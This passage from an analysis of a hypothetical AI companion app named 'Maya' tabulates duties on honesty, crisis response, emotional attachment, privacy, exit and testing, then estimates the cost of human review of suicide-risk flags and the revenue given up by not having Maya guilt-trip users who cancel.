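| Honesty | AI notice and truthful answers | Maya leaves her role when sincerely asked | No suggestion that the app is a therapist |
| Evidence | A reasonable basis for the claim about habits | Support for any claim that Maya relieves loneliness | A randomised trial of this app |
| Crisis response | Recognise explicit danger and offer a local helpline | End role-play in an emergency | Better detection and a route to professional care |
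| Attachment | No pressure to stay | No guilt, jealousy or offers timed to loneliness | Checks on whether users put off treatment |
| Confidentiality | Editable memory and no advertising based on chats | More protection for intimate disclosures | Tighter control of health information |
| Exit | Quick cancellation and downloadable notes | Notice before Maya changes or disappears | Time to find other support |
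| Testing | Simulated crises and an incident log | Long, emotional conversations | Tracking of users who get worse |

With 20,000 subscribers, the app would bring in $2.4 million a year before app store fees and the cost of the model. If its users resembled ChatGPT's, about 30 a week would show signs of suicidal planning. The hypothetical detector described earlier would flag 27 of them, along with about 200 users who showed no such signs. Reviewing the flags at ten minutes each would take one employee about 38 hours a week.

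Reviewing every flag within an hour would be much more expensive, because someone would have to be on duty day and night. That takes more than four full-time employees, which at $60,000 each comes to about $250,000 a year, or roughly a tenth of revenue. For the plain habit coach, it would be reasonable to show a helpline automatically and, with users' consent, have a person review a sample of cases during working hours. If the company advertised to people with anxiety, it would be inviting customers who are more likely to be in danger, and requiring faster review would be easier to justify.

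Maya would add little to the payroll. Her main cost would be the revenue the company gives up by not having her sound hurt when someone cancels. The anxiety claim would require a trial of several hundred people and might also make the app a medical device. The company could avoid both by dropping the claim, but it would still need a crisis protocol, because some people who sign up to build better habits will be suicidal.
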